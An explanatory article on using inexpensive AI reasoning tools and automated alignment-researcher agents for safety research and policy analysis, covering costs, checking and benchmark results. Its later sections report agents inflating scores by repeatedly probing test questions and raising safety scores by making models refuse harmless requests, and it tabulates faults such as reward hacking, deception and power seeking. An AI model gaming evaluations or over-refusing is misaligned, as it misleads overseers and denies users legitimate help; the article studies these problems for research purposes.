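# Using inexpensive AI reasoning tools to assist alignment research and policy analysis

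## What the tools are and the argument for using them

Since about 2020, AI safety researchers have proposed giving part of their work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. That work includes researching how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, studying how those systems work internally, and analysing public policy on AI. A model that reasons through a problem before answering now costs cents or dollars per task, and AI companies and government departments have begun to try this approach. Supporters argue that expert time is scarce in all of these areas and that models can now do some of the work cheaply.

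### Language models, tokens and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces an answer one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. Companies that run the models charge by the token for both the user's input and the model's output.

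A reasoning tool is a language model, alone or inside a larger program, that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Developers train the model on problems whose answers a computer can check, and it learns to write out its intermediate working, known as a chain of thought, before the answer. A longer chain uses more tokens and often gives a better result. James Tillman writes in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, that this was true of the earliest reasoning models only up to a limit. If a model had never used more than 100,000 tokens on a task in training, letting it use a million would not help. Tillman thinks developers have begun to lift that limit only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Where they have, a user with a harder problem can buy more reasoning. The gains probably come most easily in fields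 such as mathematics, where partial progress is easy to recognise.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search or code. The model writes a search query or some code, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that do experimental research. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a method for training a fault out of another model, runs the training for about half an hour on one graphics processor, checks the scores and tries again. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls such an agent an automated alignment researcher, or AAR.

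### What the work consists of

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Much of it consists of experiments. For example, if a model tends to agree with whatever its user already believes, a researcher might propose a way to train out the habit, run the training, and then check that the fix also works on questions not used in training and that the model has not become worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues say this loop is slow and still limited by human researchers' time. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes such experiments from the engineering work of making a particular system better behaved, and both from conceptual work, which means deciding what to aim for and how to measure it.

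Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model when it produces an output. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that may correspond to concepts. A typical small task is to take one feature, collect the passages of text on which it is most active, and write a one-line description of what they have in common, such as "names of cities" or "closing lines of letters". The task is easy to explain, but a large model can have far more features than any team could label by hand.

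Policy analysis means gathering, comparing and judging evidence to inform a decision by a government or another institution. An official might have a week to summarise two hundred responses to a public consultation on AI for a minister. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how officials already use AI models for this kind of reading, either by pasting a response into a chat window or by running a script that sends a whole archive through a commercial system. Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, explains that such tools are attractive because policymakers often have to decide quickly, with limited information and few analysts. Nesta, a British innovation charity, has built a tool called Policy Atlas that finds and summarises policy evidence, and its pilots have included 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care.

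### From Elicit to automated researchers

Ought, a non-profit machine-learning lab, tested the idea early. *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (jungofthewon, 2020) announced a trial of an assistant in Ought's tool Elicit, built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Looking back on 2021, Ought described high-quality research as a bottleneck to important progress and hoped Elicit would make good reasoning accessible to people who lacked the training or time. The lab started with literature reviews because, according to Ought's *Elicit*, researchers wanted help with them most and scholars had already worked out how to do them well. An OECD account describes how a researcher runs a search, skims the first few papers, follows their references, and soon has more to read than anyone could manage. Elicit follows the same trail of references faster and more systematically.

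Ought's approach was to break research into small steps that a person could understand and to supervise those steps, because people who need a long-range forecast or a policy decision can't wait for the outcome to train a model on it. About 1,500 people a month were using Elicit at the time. Elicit has since become an independent public benefit corporation, and says it has a following of more than five million researchers and 138 million papers to search.

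OpenAI proposed a related idea for a different reason. Jan Leike, later its head of alignment, sketched an early form in a March 2022 post called "An MVP for alignment", which *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is a first version just good enough to be useful.) OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described the idea more fully that August. The company knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. It proposed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to have it work on the problems that came later.

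The plan depends on OpenAI's belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with help from other models, so human researchers could spend more and more of their time reviewing. OpenAI also thought a fairly narrow system would be enough, one with human-level ability in the relevant fields and no unrestricted access to the internet. It conceded that its 2022 models were not capable enough, and that the weakest model able to help might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it first. If so, the plan would yield little.

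A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a more definite aim. It announced a new team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then scale up with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team also planned to automate interpretability work by automating the search for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. The approach has spread well beyond that team. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls the use of AI to speed up safety research the AI labs' main alignment strategy, and even its critics Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call it a leading proposal.

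Meanwhile, Lukas Finnveden wrote about the quality of human judgement, which had also interested Ought. Finnveden's *Project ideas* (2024) listed ways AI could help society learn and agree on what is true, along with tools and organisations that somebody might start. Finnveden returned to the topic that August in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). These writers use "epistemics" to mean how people come to know things. The essay names Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, as one of its forerunners. Gooen had set out claims and open questions about forecasting and reasoning with language models.

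Forethought combined the two lines of thought. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists automated alignment research alongside forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation tools, and urges people to deliberately speed up the helpful applications. It also recommends planning for a world in which cognitive work is abundant and projects that once needed far too many hours become practical. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tools to build, from software that traces a claim to its origin to automated briefings for people facing a decision.

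### The case for building more of them

The argument starts from a scarcity of careful investigation, which takes skilled people so long that most questions never get it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that a first-rate forecast on a question of one's own used to take a team of top human forecasters several weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Finnveden observes that society has some ability to agree where the evidence is overwhelming, and expects cheap, competent AI labour to produce equally strong evidence on much harder topics. One proposed organisation would imitate GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its research in enough detail for critics to check, but would cover a far wider range of subjects. Another would resemble the Congressional Budget Office, the non-partisan agency that supplies the US Congress with estimates, and would use the best available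 AI to advise on policy.

Finnveden considers better analysis very important. Very few people want an AI system to seize power, so if one does, Finnveden thinks the most likely reason is that somebody underestimated a real risk. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people could be expected to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is a personal judgement that the essay does not derive from a model, but it explains why someone worried about AI would want analysts to use more of it.

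AI tools can also be tested in a way that human analysts cannot, because analysts already know how recent events turned out. Researchers can control what a model has seen, so they can ask it about events after its training data ends and compare one method of reasoning with another.

Pace is another reason to use AI tools in alignment research. AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to keep up. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests starting with research that experiments or formal methods can check, doing a huge amount of it, and then using the results to help automate the remaining conceptual work.

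Finnveden argues against waiting for stronger models to do this work, because their analysis may come too late. AI training benefits from feedback, and engineers learn whether a technology works much sooner than advisers learn whether a policy was wise, so the technologies that cause trouble may arrive before good advice about them. An institution that people will need to trust in ten years may also have to start building its track record now. Finally, people may agree to give weight to an AI-based method before they know which side of a controversy it will favour, but refuse once they know.

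Finnveden's second essay distinguishes uses of AI that help people understand the world (forecasting, policy development, strategy, philosophy) from uses that help them build things (coding, AI research, biology, robotics), a distinction that much of the later debate takes for granted. Building tends to offer quick feedback, precise mathematical models and self-contained problems, while understanding depends more on messy evidence from many fields and suffers more from political bias. Finnveden grants that each contrast has exceptions, but thinks they hold often enough that deliberate effort could advance understanding ahead of building, and suspects, without being confident, that this would be good. The tools also have to be flexible. Software that perfectly combined the results of randomised trials of medical treatments would do little for strategy as a whole, whereas an assistant for threat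 modelling or policy analysis might do a lot. Elicit began with literature review, which is only a first step by that standard, and Ought also saw it as one.

Forethought thinks current models are good enough for a first version of many tools. Its *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting assistant step by step. The user asks a loose question about the future. The software turns it into several precise ones, looks up how often comparable things have happened, searches for recent information, and returns probabilities with an explanation of how the precise questions differ from the one the user had in mind. Current models can already do each of these things well enough to be useful. The same is true of a simple scenario planner, in which models play governments and companies in many runs of an imagined crisis, although it is hard to tell whether the resulting stories reflect anything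 real.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the larger obstacle to building useful tools is now development effort, not the quality of the underlying models. Model quality was the central constraint two years earlier, and it still limits how good a tool can become, but many useful tools could probably run on existing models. Forethought is fairly confident that a number of applications could already be very useful, and that they do not exist because nobody has put in the work.

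Forethought expects that obstacle to shrink as AI takes over more of the research and programming. An organisation with enough computing power could then build finished tools by having models do the researchers' work, run the experiments and perhaps train specialised systems. At that point computing power becomes a constraint, and the best tools may come from whoever can pay for the most of it. Adoption and trust become constraints too. A good tool doesn't help if the right people ignore it, and early products shape what people come to rely on, so one that doesn't deserve their trust might be hard to replace.

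The last constraint is ground truth, a way for developers to check whether an output is good. Coding agents have succeeded partly because developers can test whether a program works. Forecasts can be scored once the event has happened. An attempt to clarify a difficult concept has no such test, and readers may find it satisfying even when it has clarified nothing. Forethought thinks most tools can become fairly useful without solving this problem, by relying on the underlying models' general good sense. The lack of ground truth becomes a problem when developers try to make the tools excellent. Human judges could evaluate the outputs, but their judgement makes up a growing share of the cost as machines take over the rest of the work.

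These constraints affect some applications more than others. Forecasting has a clear record of successes and failures, which should help with both quality and trust, and the most useful preparation for it now may be work on data, such as training models only on text from before a fixed date. For a tool that tracks misinformation, the central question is whether people trust it and whether they should. The main problem in conceptual research is the lack of ground truth, and Cotton-Barratt likewise says that conceptual alignment work has no verifiable signs of progress. Forethought therefore recommends doing some slow jobs now, such as recording how researchers argue with one another while they work, which cheap AI labour may not speed up later.

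### Five premises

The writers above address different readers and stress different points. Taken together, their case rests on five premises.

1. **A usable result costs less than one made by hand.** The price includes the tokens, the failed attempts and the checking cost, which is the time and money needed to find out whether an output is right.

2. **The results matter to safety or policy.** The tasks that the tools do well have to include some whose completion makes an AI system safer, or tells a decision-maker something worth knowing.

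3. **Protective work gains more than dangerous work.** An agent that can run an alignment experiment can also run one that makes models more capable. The case requires differential acceleration, meaning that the tools speed up protective work more than the work that creates the danger.

4. **Users trust the tools to the right degree.** With too little trust, sound analysis goes unread. With too much, users fall into overreliance: they accept an output that is wrong when they could have known better.

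5. **Decisions improve.** The analysis has to reach someone who can act on it, and has to change what that person does for the better. Its decision value is how much better the expected outcome is because the decision-maker had it.

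## What a usable result costs

In the first premise, "inexpensive" can refer to any of three amounts. The price per token is what the provider charges for each token the model reads or writes. The price per completed task covers all the tokens the model uses to produce an answer, right or wrong. The cost per accepted result also includes the cost of rejected answers and of checking. The premise depends on the cost per accepted result, which, unlike the price per token, can't be looked up in a price list.

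### What providers charge

OpenAI charges separate per-token rates for input, output, and cached input, which is text that the model has recently processed and can process again at a discount. A reasoning tool's chain of thought counts as output, the most expensive kind.

The table shows list prices from late 2026 and what an official would pay to summarise two hundred consultation responses at those prices. The cost is based on 1,000 tokens per response and 200 tokens per summary.

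| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 200 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $3.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $3.20 |

The Luna price comes from OpenAI's price list, the Sol and Astra prices from programmer Simon Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), and the last row from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Even the most expensive models would read the whole consultation for less than the price of a sandwich. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, says that OpenAI halves its rates for jobs that can wait, but charges a higher rate for the entire request if the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Sending long documents separately can therefore be cheaper.

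Prices for inexpensive models have fallen quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). OpenAI said then that large-scale document analysis could become economical to run broadly. GPT-5.6 Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs half as much for input and less than half as much for output.

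Token prices are a poor guide to the price of a task, however, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum, at the same price per token. The previous Astra cost 25% more per token, yet its maximum-effort drawing cost 63.21 cents. Each figure comes from a single drawing, so the exact amounts mean little, but a buyer who compared only token prices would have expected the new model to be cheaper at every setting.

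The cost of a task can also fall by more than the price of tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. The new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the old one at less than a third of the cost, although its token prices had fallen by only a fifth. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models use fewer output tokens. A 60% cut in the price of cached input probably helped too, since an agent rereads its growing record of the task at every step. On the same test, Astra cost 5% as much as Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models have the same input and output prices. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in September that "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price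 per completed task.

### How fast the price of a given ability falls

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance falls. It chose milestones, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each one. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 could beat its score for 12 cents per million. Epoch's trend line for this milestone falls 40-fold a year. Across all the milestones, on six benchmarks, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest drops came in the last year of the data, which ends in early 2025, and Epoch was unsure that they would continue.

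Epoch's figures are prices per token, so they miss any growth in the number of tokens a model uses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by calculating what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They combined records of the tokens each model used with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, for tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Their regression has the form

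log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × date

where the logit of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. The coefficient c then gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. The main analysis left out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price, since a cost-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose it.

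By this measure, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Including every model cuts the rate of decline by almost half. The software engineering estimate is shaky because it rests on only 21 prices. For the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring.

Gundlach and colleagues say their figure is so far below Epoch's because they counted tokens, studied a later period, and included many more models. The later period seems the weakest explanation, since Epoch saw its fastest drops late in its data. Counting tokens matters more for planning a budget, so the 5- to 10-fold figure is safer to use.

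List prices fall much more slowly than either estimate. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked model prices within each market tier and found that they halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, although both trend lines fit the data loosely. Flagship prices showed almost no steady decline. These slower declines are compatible with the steeper estimates because a cheap model in 2026 can do far more than a cheap model could in 2024. Companies keep charging a high price for their best model, while last year's best performance becomes available in cheaper ones.

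Someone who always uses the best model doesn't get the savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

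This affects alignment research more than policy analysis. Summarising consultation responses is the same task every year, so an official can wait for the price to drop, but a researcher testing whether the newest model is dangerous has to run that model. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new reasoning models might cost millions of dollars a year. Waiting would be cheaper, but by then many other people could afford the same capabilities, and the evaluation would come too late to help anyone prepare.

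### Whether long tasks are getting more expensive

Benchmark questions are mostly short. Research also involves tasks that take a person hours or days, and it is less clear how the cost of those tasks has changed. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this question in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He started from the 50% time horizons reported by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. These horizons have grown exponentially for years, but Ord pointed out that the headline figures leave out the cost. If the cost of a task grows faster than its length, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

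Ord defined an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon, divided by that horizon in hours. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. Ord took the costs from a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against its budget per task. Each curve climbs steeply and then flattens. A model's "sweet spot" is the point on its curve with the lowest hourly cost. Its "saturation point" is further along, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

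At their most cost-effective task lengths, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more at the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an older, more expensive model, and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date.

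A reply in 2026 used METR's records of individual attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. For tasks near each model's horizon that the model had completed, it divided the token cost by the cost of paying a person to do the same work. The typical ratio for current frontier models was about 3%, and it had not risen from one model to the next. Counting failed attempts raised the ratio for some reasoning models but produced no upward trend. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months.

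The two calculations differ mainly because Ord used spending limits and the reply used actual spending. The median cost of GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, but on METR's chart its horizon reaches that range only when the limit is above $10 per task. The limit has to be high enough to allow occasional successes on much longer tasks, which raise the horizon. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

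So both sets of figures can be right. Ord's describe the cost of getting the last bit of performance out of a model, and the reply's describe the cost of a typical success. They conflict over what to expect in practical use, where the reply has better evidence because it covers more models and uses the cost of actual tasks. But the reply's figures are biased toward low costs, because models succeed more often on cheap tasks and a median doesn't reflect the few very expensive runs that a buyer still has to pay for. Longer tasks also can't explain why the cost of frontier models rose in Gundlach and colleagues' data, where the questions stayed the same. The safest reading is that agents remain much cheaper than people for work well within their abilities, and that this advantage shrinks by an uncertain amount for work near the limit of those abilities.

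### Adding the cost of checking

None of these figures includes the checking cost. Let *g* be the cost of generating an output, *v* the cost of checking it, and *p* the share of outputs that pass the check. For an agent that runs experiments, *g* includes the computer time as well as the tokens. A batch of *N* outputs costs *N*(*g* + *v*) and yields *pN* accepted results, so

cost per accepted result = (*g* + *v*)/*p*

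Suppose a model drafts a summary of the evidence for 50 cents, an analyst spends $25 worth of time checking it, and half the summaries pass. Each accepted summary then costs ($0.50 + $25)/0.5 = $51, about a hundred times the price of generating one. If the model were free, the cost would fall to $50, whereas halving the checking cost would bring it down to $26.

A better model can therefore be worth a much higher price. If one that costs $5 per summary raises the pass rate to 75%, an accepted summary costs $40, even though generation costs ten times as much. A small improvement can also justify extra spending. For Willison's pelican drawings, moving from high to maximum effort added 77 cents per attempt. If an analyst's task had the same generation costs and each check cost $25, the extra reasoning would pay for itself if it raised the pass rate from 50% to just under 52%.

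The formula gives the average cost over a batch of tasks. It can underestimate the cost of a single task, because a model that fails once may fail every time for the same reason, in which case paying for more attempts won't help.

Checks also miss some errors. If a share *q* of the accepted results are wrong, and each causes a loss *L*, the full cost per accepted result is (*g* + *v*)/*p* + *qL*. The table compares two ways of checking the 50-cent summaries, assuming half the summaries are right. Both checks accept 95% of the right ones. The careful check also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, and the quick check accepts 30%.

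| | Careful check ($25) | Quick check ($5) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs accepted | 50% | 62.5% |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 5% | 24% |
| Cost per accepted result | $51 | $8.80 |
| Cost if each error loses $100 | $56 | $32.80 |
| Cost if each error loses $1,000 | $101 | $248.80 |

The quick check is the better choice until an error costs about $220. Above that, the added losses from missed errors exceed the money saved on checking. A quick check may be enough for a background note that nobody will act on, but it would be a poor way to verify that a model is safe to release.

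Automatic screening can lower the cost without accepting more errors. Suppose a program checks, for 10 cents per summary, whether every quotation appears in its source, and this removes 80% of the bad summaries and 10% of the good ones. The analyst then does the careful check only on the rest. The cost per accepted summary falls from $51 to about $33, and only about 1% of the accepted summaries are wrong.

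### When the tools save money

A tool saves money when an accepted result costs less than *h*, the cost of having a person do the work. Leaving aside missed errors, that means (*g* + *v*)/*p* < *h*, or

*p* > *g*/*h* + *v*/*h*

The tool saves money if its pass rate is higher than the combined cost of generating and checking an output, as a fraction of the cost of doing the task by hand. If generation costs 3% of the human price, as in the reply to Ord, and checking takes a fifth of the time the task would take by hand, the pass rate has to be above 23%.

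Many repetitive tasks meet that condition easily. In tasks such as sorting consultation responses by topic or writing one-line labels for features, each output is much like the next, so the user can spread the setup cost over all of them. Two days of an engineer's time at $120 an hour comes to $1,920, which adds $19.20 to each of 100 accepted results but only 19 cents to each of 10,000. The user can also check a random sample to estimate the error rate and decide whether the job can tolerate it. Alignment experiments that a program can score have a similar advantage, because checking them takes almost no human time. The price of a fixed task also keeps falling.

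Agents are less likely to save money on long tasks. Suppose an agent completes half of all eight-hour tasks, with the same 3% and one-fifth costs, and a person charges $120 an hour. An accepted eight-hour result costs about $440 with the agent, compared with $960 by hand. If the agent's risk of failing is constant throughout the work, it will complete a quarter of sixteen-hour tasks, and each success will cost about $1,770, compared with $1,920 by hand. It will complete one in eight twenty-four-hour tasks, and each success will cost about $5,300, compared with $2,880. The agent would stay cheaper than the person on longer tasks if it became less likely to fail as it got further into a task, or if it were better overall. Cheaper tokens would make very little difference, because most of the money goes on checking.

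The condition is impossible to meet if the only way to check a result is to redo the work, because *v* then equals *h* and the pass rate would have to be above 100%. OpenAI's plan for automating alignment research depends on being able to check results without redoing the work.

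## Alignment research that can be scored automatically

A scored task is one whose result a program can grade with a number. For example, a researcher who wants a model to lie less can train it, run it on a few hundred test questions, and have a program count the lies. frmsaul calls these "number-go-up tasks".

Agents are well suited to scored tasks because they can try an idea and use the score to choose the next one. Many copies can do this at once, and most of their ideas can fail, since a failed attempt uses only tokens and computer time. Users also don't have to rely on the agent's account of the result, so frmsaul thinks people could give such tasks even to models they don't trust. In the cost formula, the checking cost is close to zero. But somebody still has to build the test, and a better score is useful only if it means a safer model.

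Anthropic ran two large experiments of this kind in 2026. In April it gave agents a single open research problem, and in August it gave them ten common faults of language models to fix.

### One cycle of an automated researcher

In the August experiment, four agents first surveyed the literature and wrote up each method they found as a short recipe. Five AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on the same fault. Their briefing defined the fault, named the benchmarks, and gave the untrained model's score on each, but showed them none of the test questions. Chen and colleagues describe a cycle that each AAR repeated for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving:

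1. **Read.** The AAR reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web, and ranks a few possible methods.
2. **Propose.** It writes a short paper on its first choice, before there are any results to explain away. One such paper dealt with sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief. It proposed asking a small model a question, challenging the answer, and having the model write two replies, one that stood by the answer and one that gave in. Training would then make the first kind of reply more likely than the second.
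3. **Get approval.** Another agent reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or has the small model imitate a stronger one, because copying Claude's good behaviour would reveal nothing about the method.
4. **Train.** The AAR trains the small model for half an hour. The models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
5. **Receive a score.** A separate program tests the trained model and returns only the overall results.
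6. **Share.** The AAR posts its result and code to a forum that the other four can read. It then starts a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

The five agents together tested about 150 methods for a typical fault.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers study a small version of that problem by using a weak model to supervise a strong one. The weak model labels a set of examples, some incorrectly, and the strong model trains on those labels. Ideally, the strong model ends up performing much better than the weak one.

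Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is the one the strong model gets after training on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than the weak model.

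The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one had 0.5 billion. Their task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. The tokens and computing cost about $18,000.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One reached 0.68 just by training the strong model on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, and then on all of them at a slower rate.

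The 0.97 score is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and keep whichever version happened to do well on the test questions. The test therefore no longer measured performance on unseen material, so the researchers tried the two best methods on other kinds of task, allowing changes to the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the 0.47 was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

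The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78 in the original experiment, so the 0.97 method may never have been tried in production. One attempt with one method is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer, though the result fits the researchers' view that agents tend to find tricks that depend on particular models and data.

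### Ten faults in small models

In August, the agents had to fix faults that public benchmarks already measure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the headroom a method closed, where headroom is the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

headroom closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

On one test of whether a model sticks to its source material, the starting score was 0.577, so a score of about 0.79 would close half the gap to a perfect score of 1.

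Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric mean is 43%. If any figure is zero, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

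The table shows the results from Anthropic's August PDF. The last column gives the time the five agents took to beat the best idea from a group of human researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the faults.

| Fault | What the model does | Headroom closed | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0.0 |
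| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | No human ideas |
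| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

Each fault had one further benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better than the untrained model. The researchers then applied one of the leading methods for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the improvement persisted. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations that might bring out the fault in another. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length. Petri is the cleanest of these tests because nobody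 had used its results to choose the methods.

In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is more encouraging than April's production test, although the agent had used the same kind of audit to choose the best set. Unlike in April, the agent worked directly on the large model, so its method didn't have to transfer from a small one.

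### How far to trust the scores

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winning methods' scores are somewhat inflated. Each score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it is probably due partly to luck.

A high benchmark score can also overstate how much the model's behaviour has changed. Petri rates behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. In Anthropic's three-turn audits, the winning method for prompt injection lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the possible improvement. For deception, the method that achieved 82% of the possible improvement on the benchmarks lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28%. A method from the middle of the deception rankings did just as well in the audit, so the later benchmark gains may have done little to improve behaviour.

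The results depend heavily on using several benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one, its best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark. The same method did well on one related benchmark but closed 2% and −12% of the headroom on two others. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark found methods that, on average, made almost no difference on benchmarks they hadn't seen.

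Agents can also raise a safety score by making the model less useful. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents worked on ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. A score of 20 meant achieving about a fifth of the possible improvement on all ten. The highest-scoring attempt got 48, but it exceeded the researchers' limit on how often the model could refuse harmless requests. The best attempt within the limit got 21.6. In 69 of the 73 attempts that failed a check, the model refused too often.

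The main experiment checked for damage to general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. But the samples were small, so a method could pass even if a score fell by up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Later versions of the study describe its results more cautiously. Anthropic's August PDF says the agents reduced the faults "while preserving general capability". The summary in Anthropic's web version says "largely preserving", which fits the measurements better. The later paper by Chen and colleagues also drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The PDF says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, whereas the paper refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The paper's wording is more accurate,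 because people choose the benchmarks and a language model grades some of the answers.

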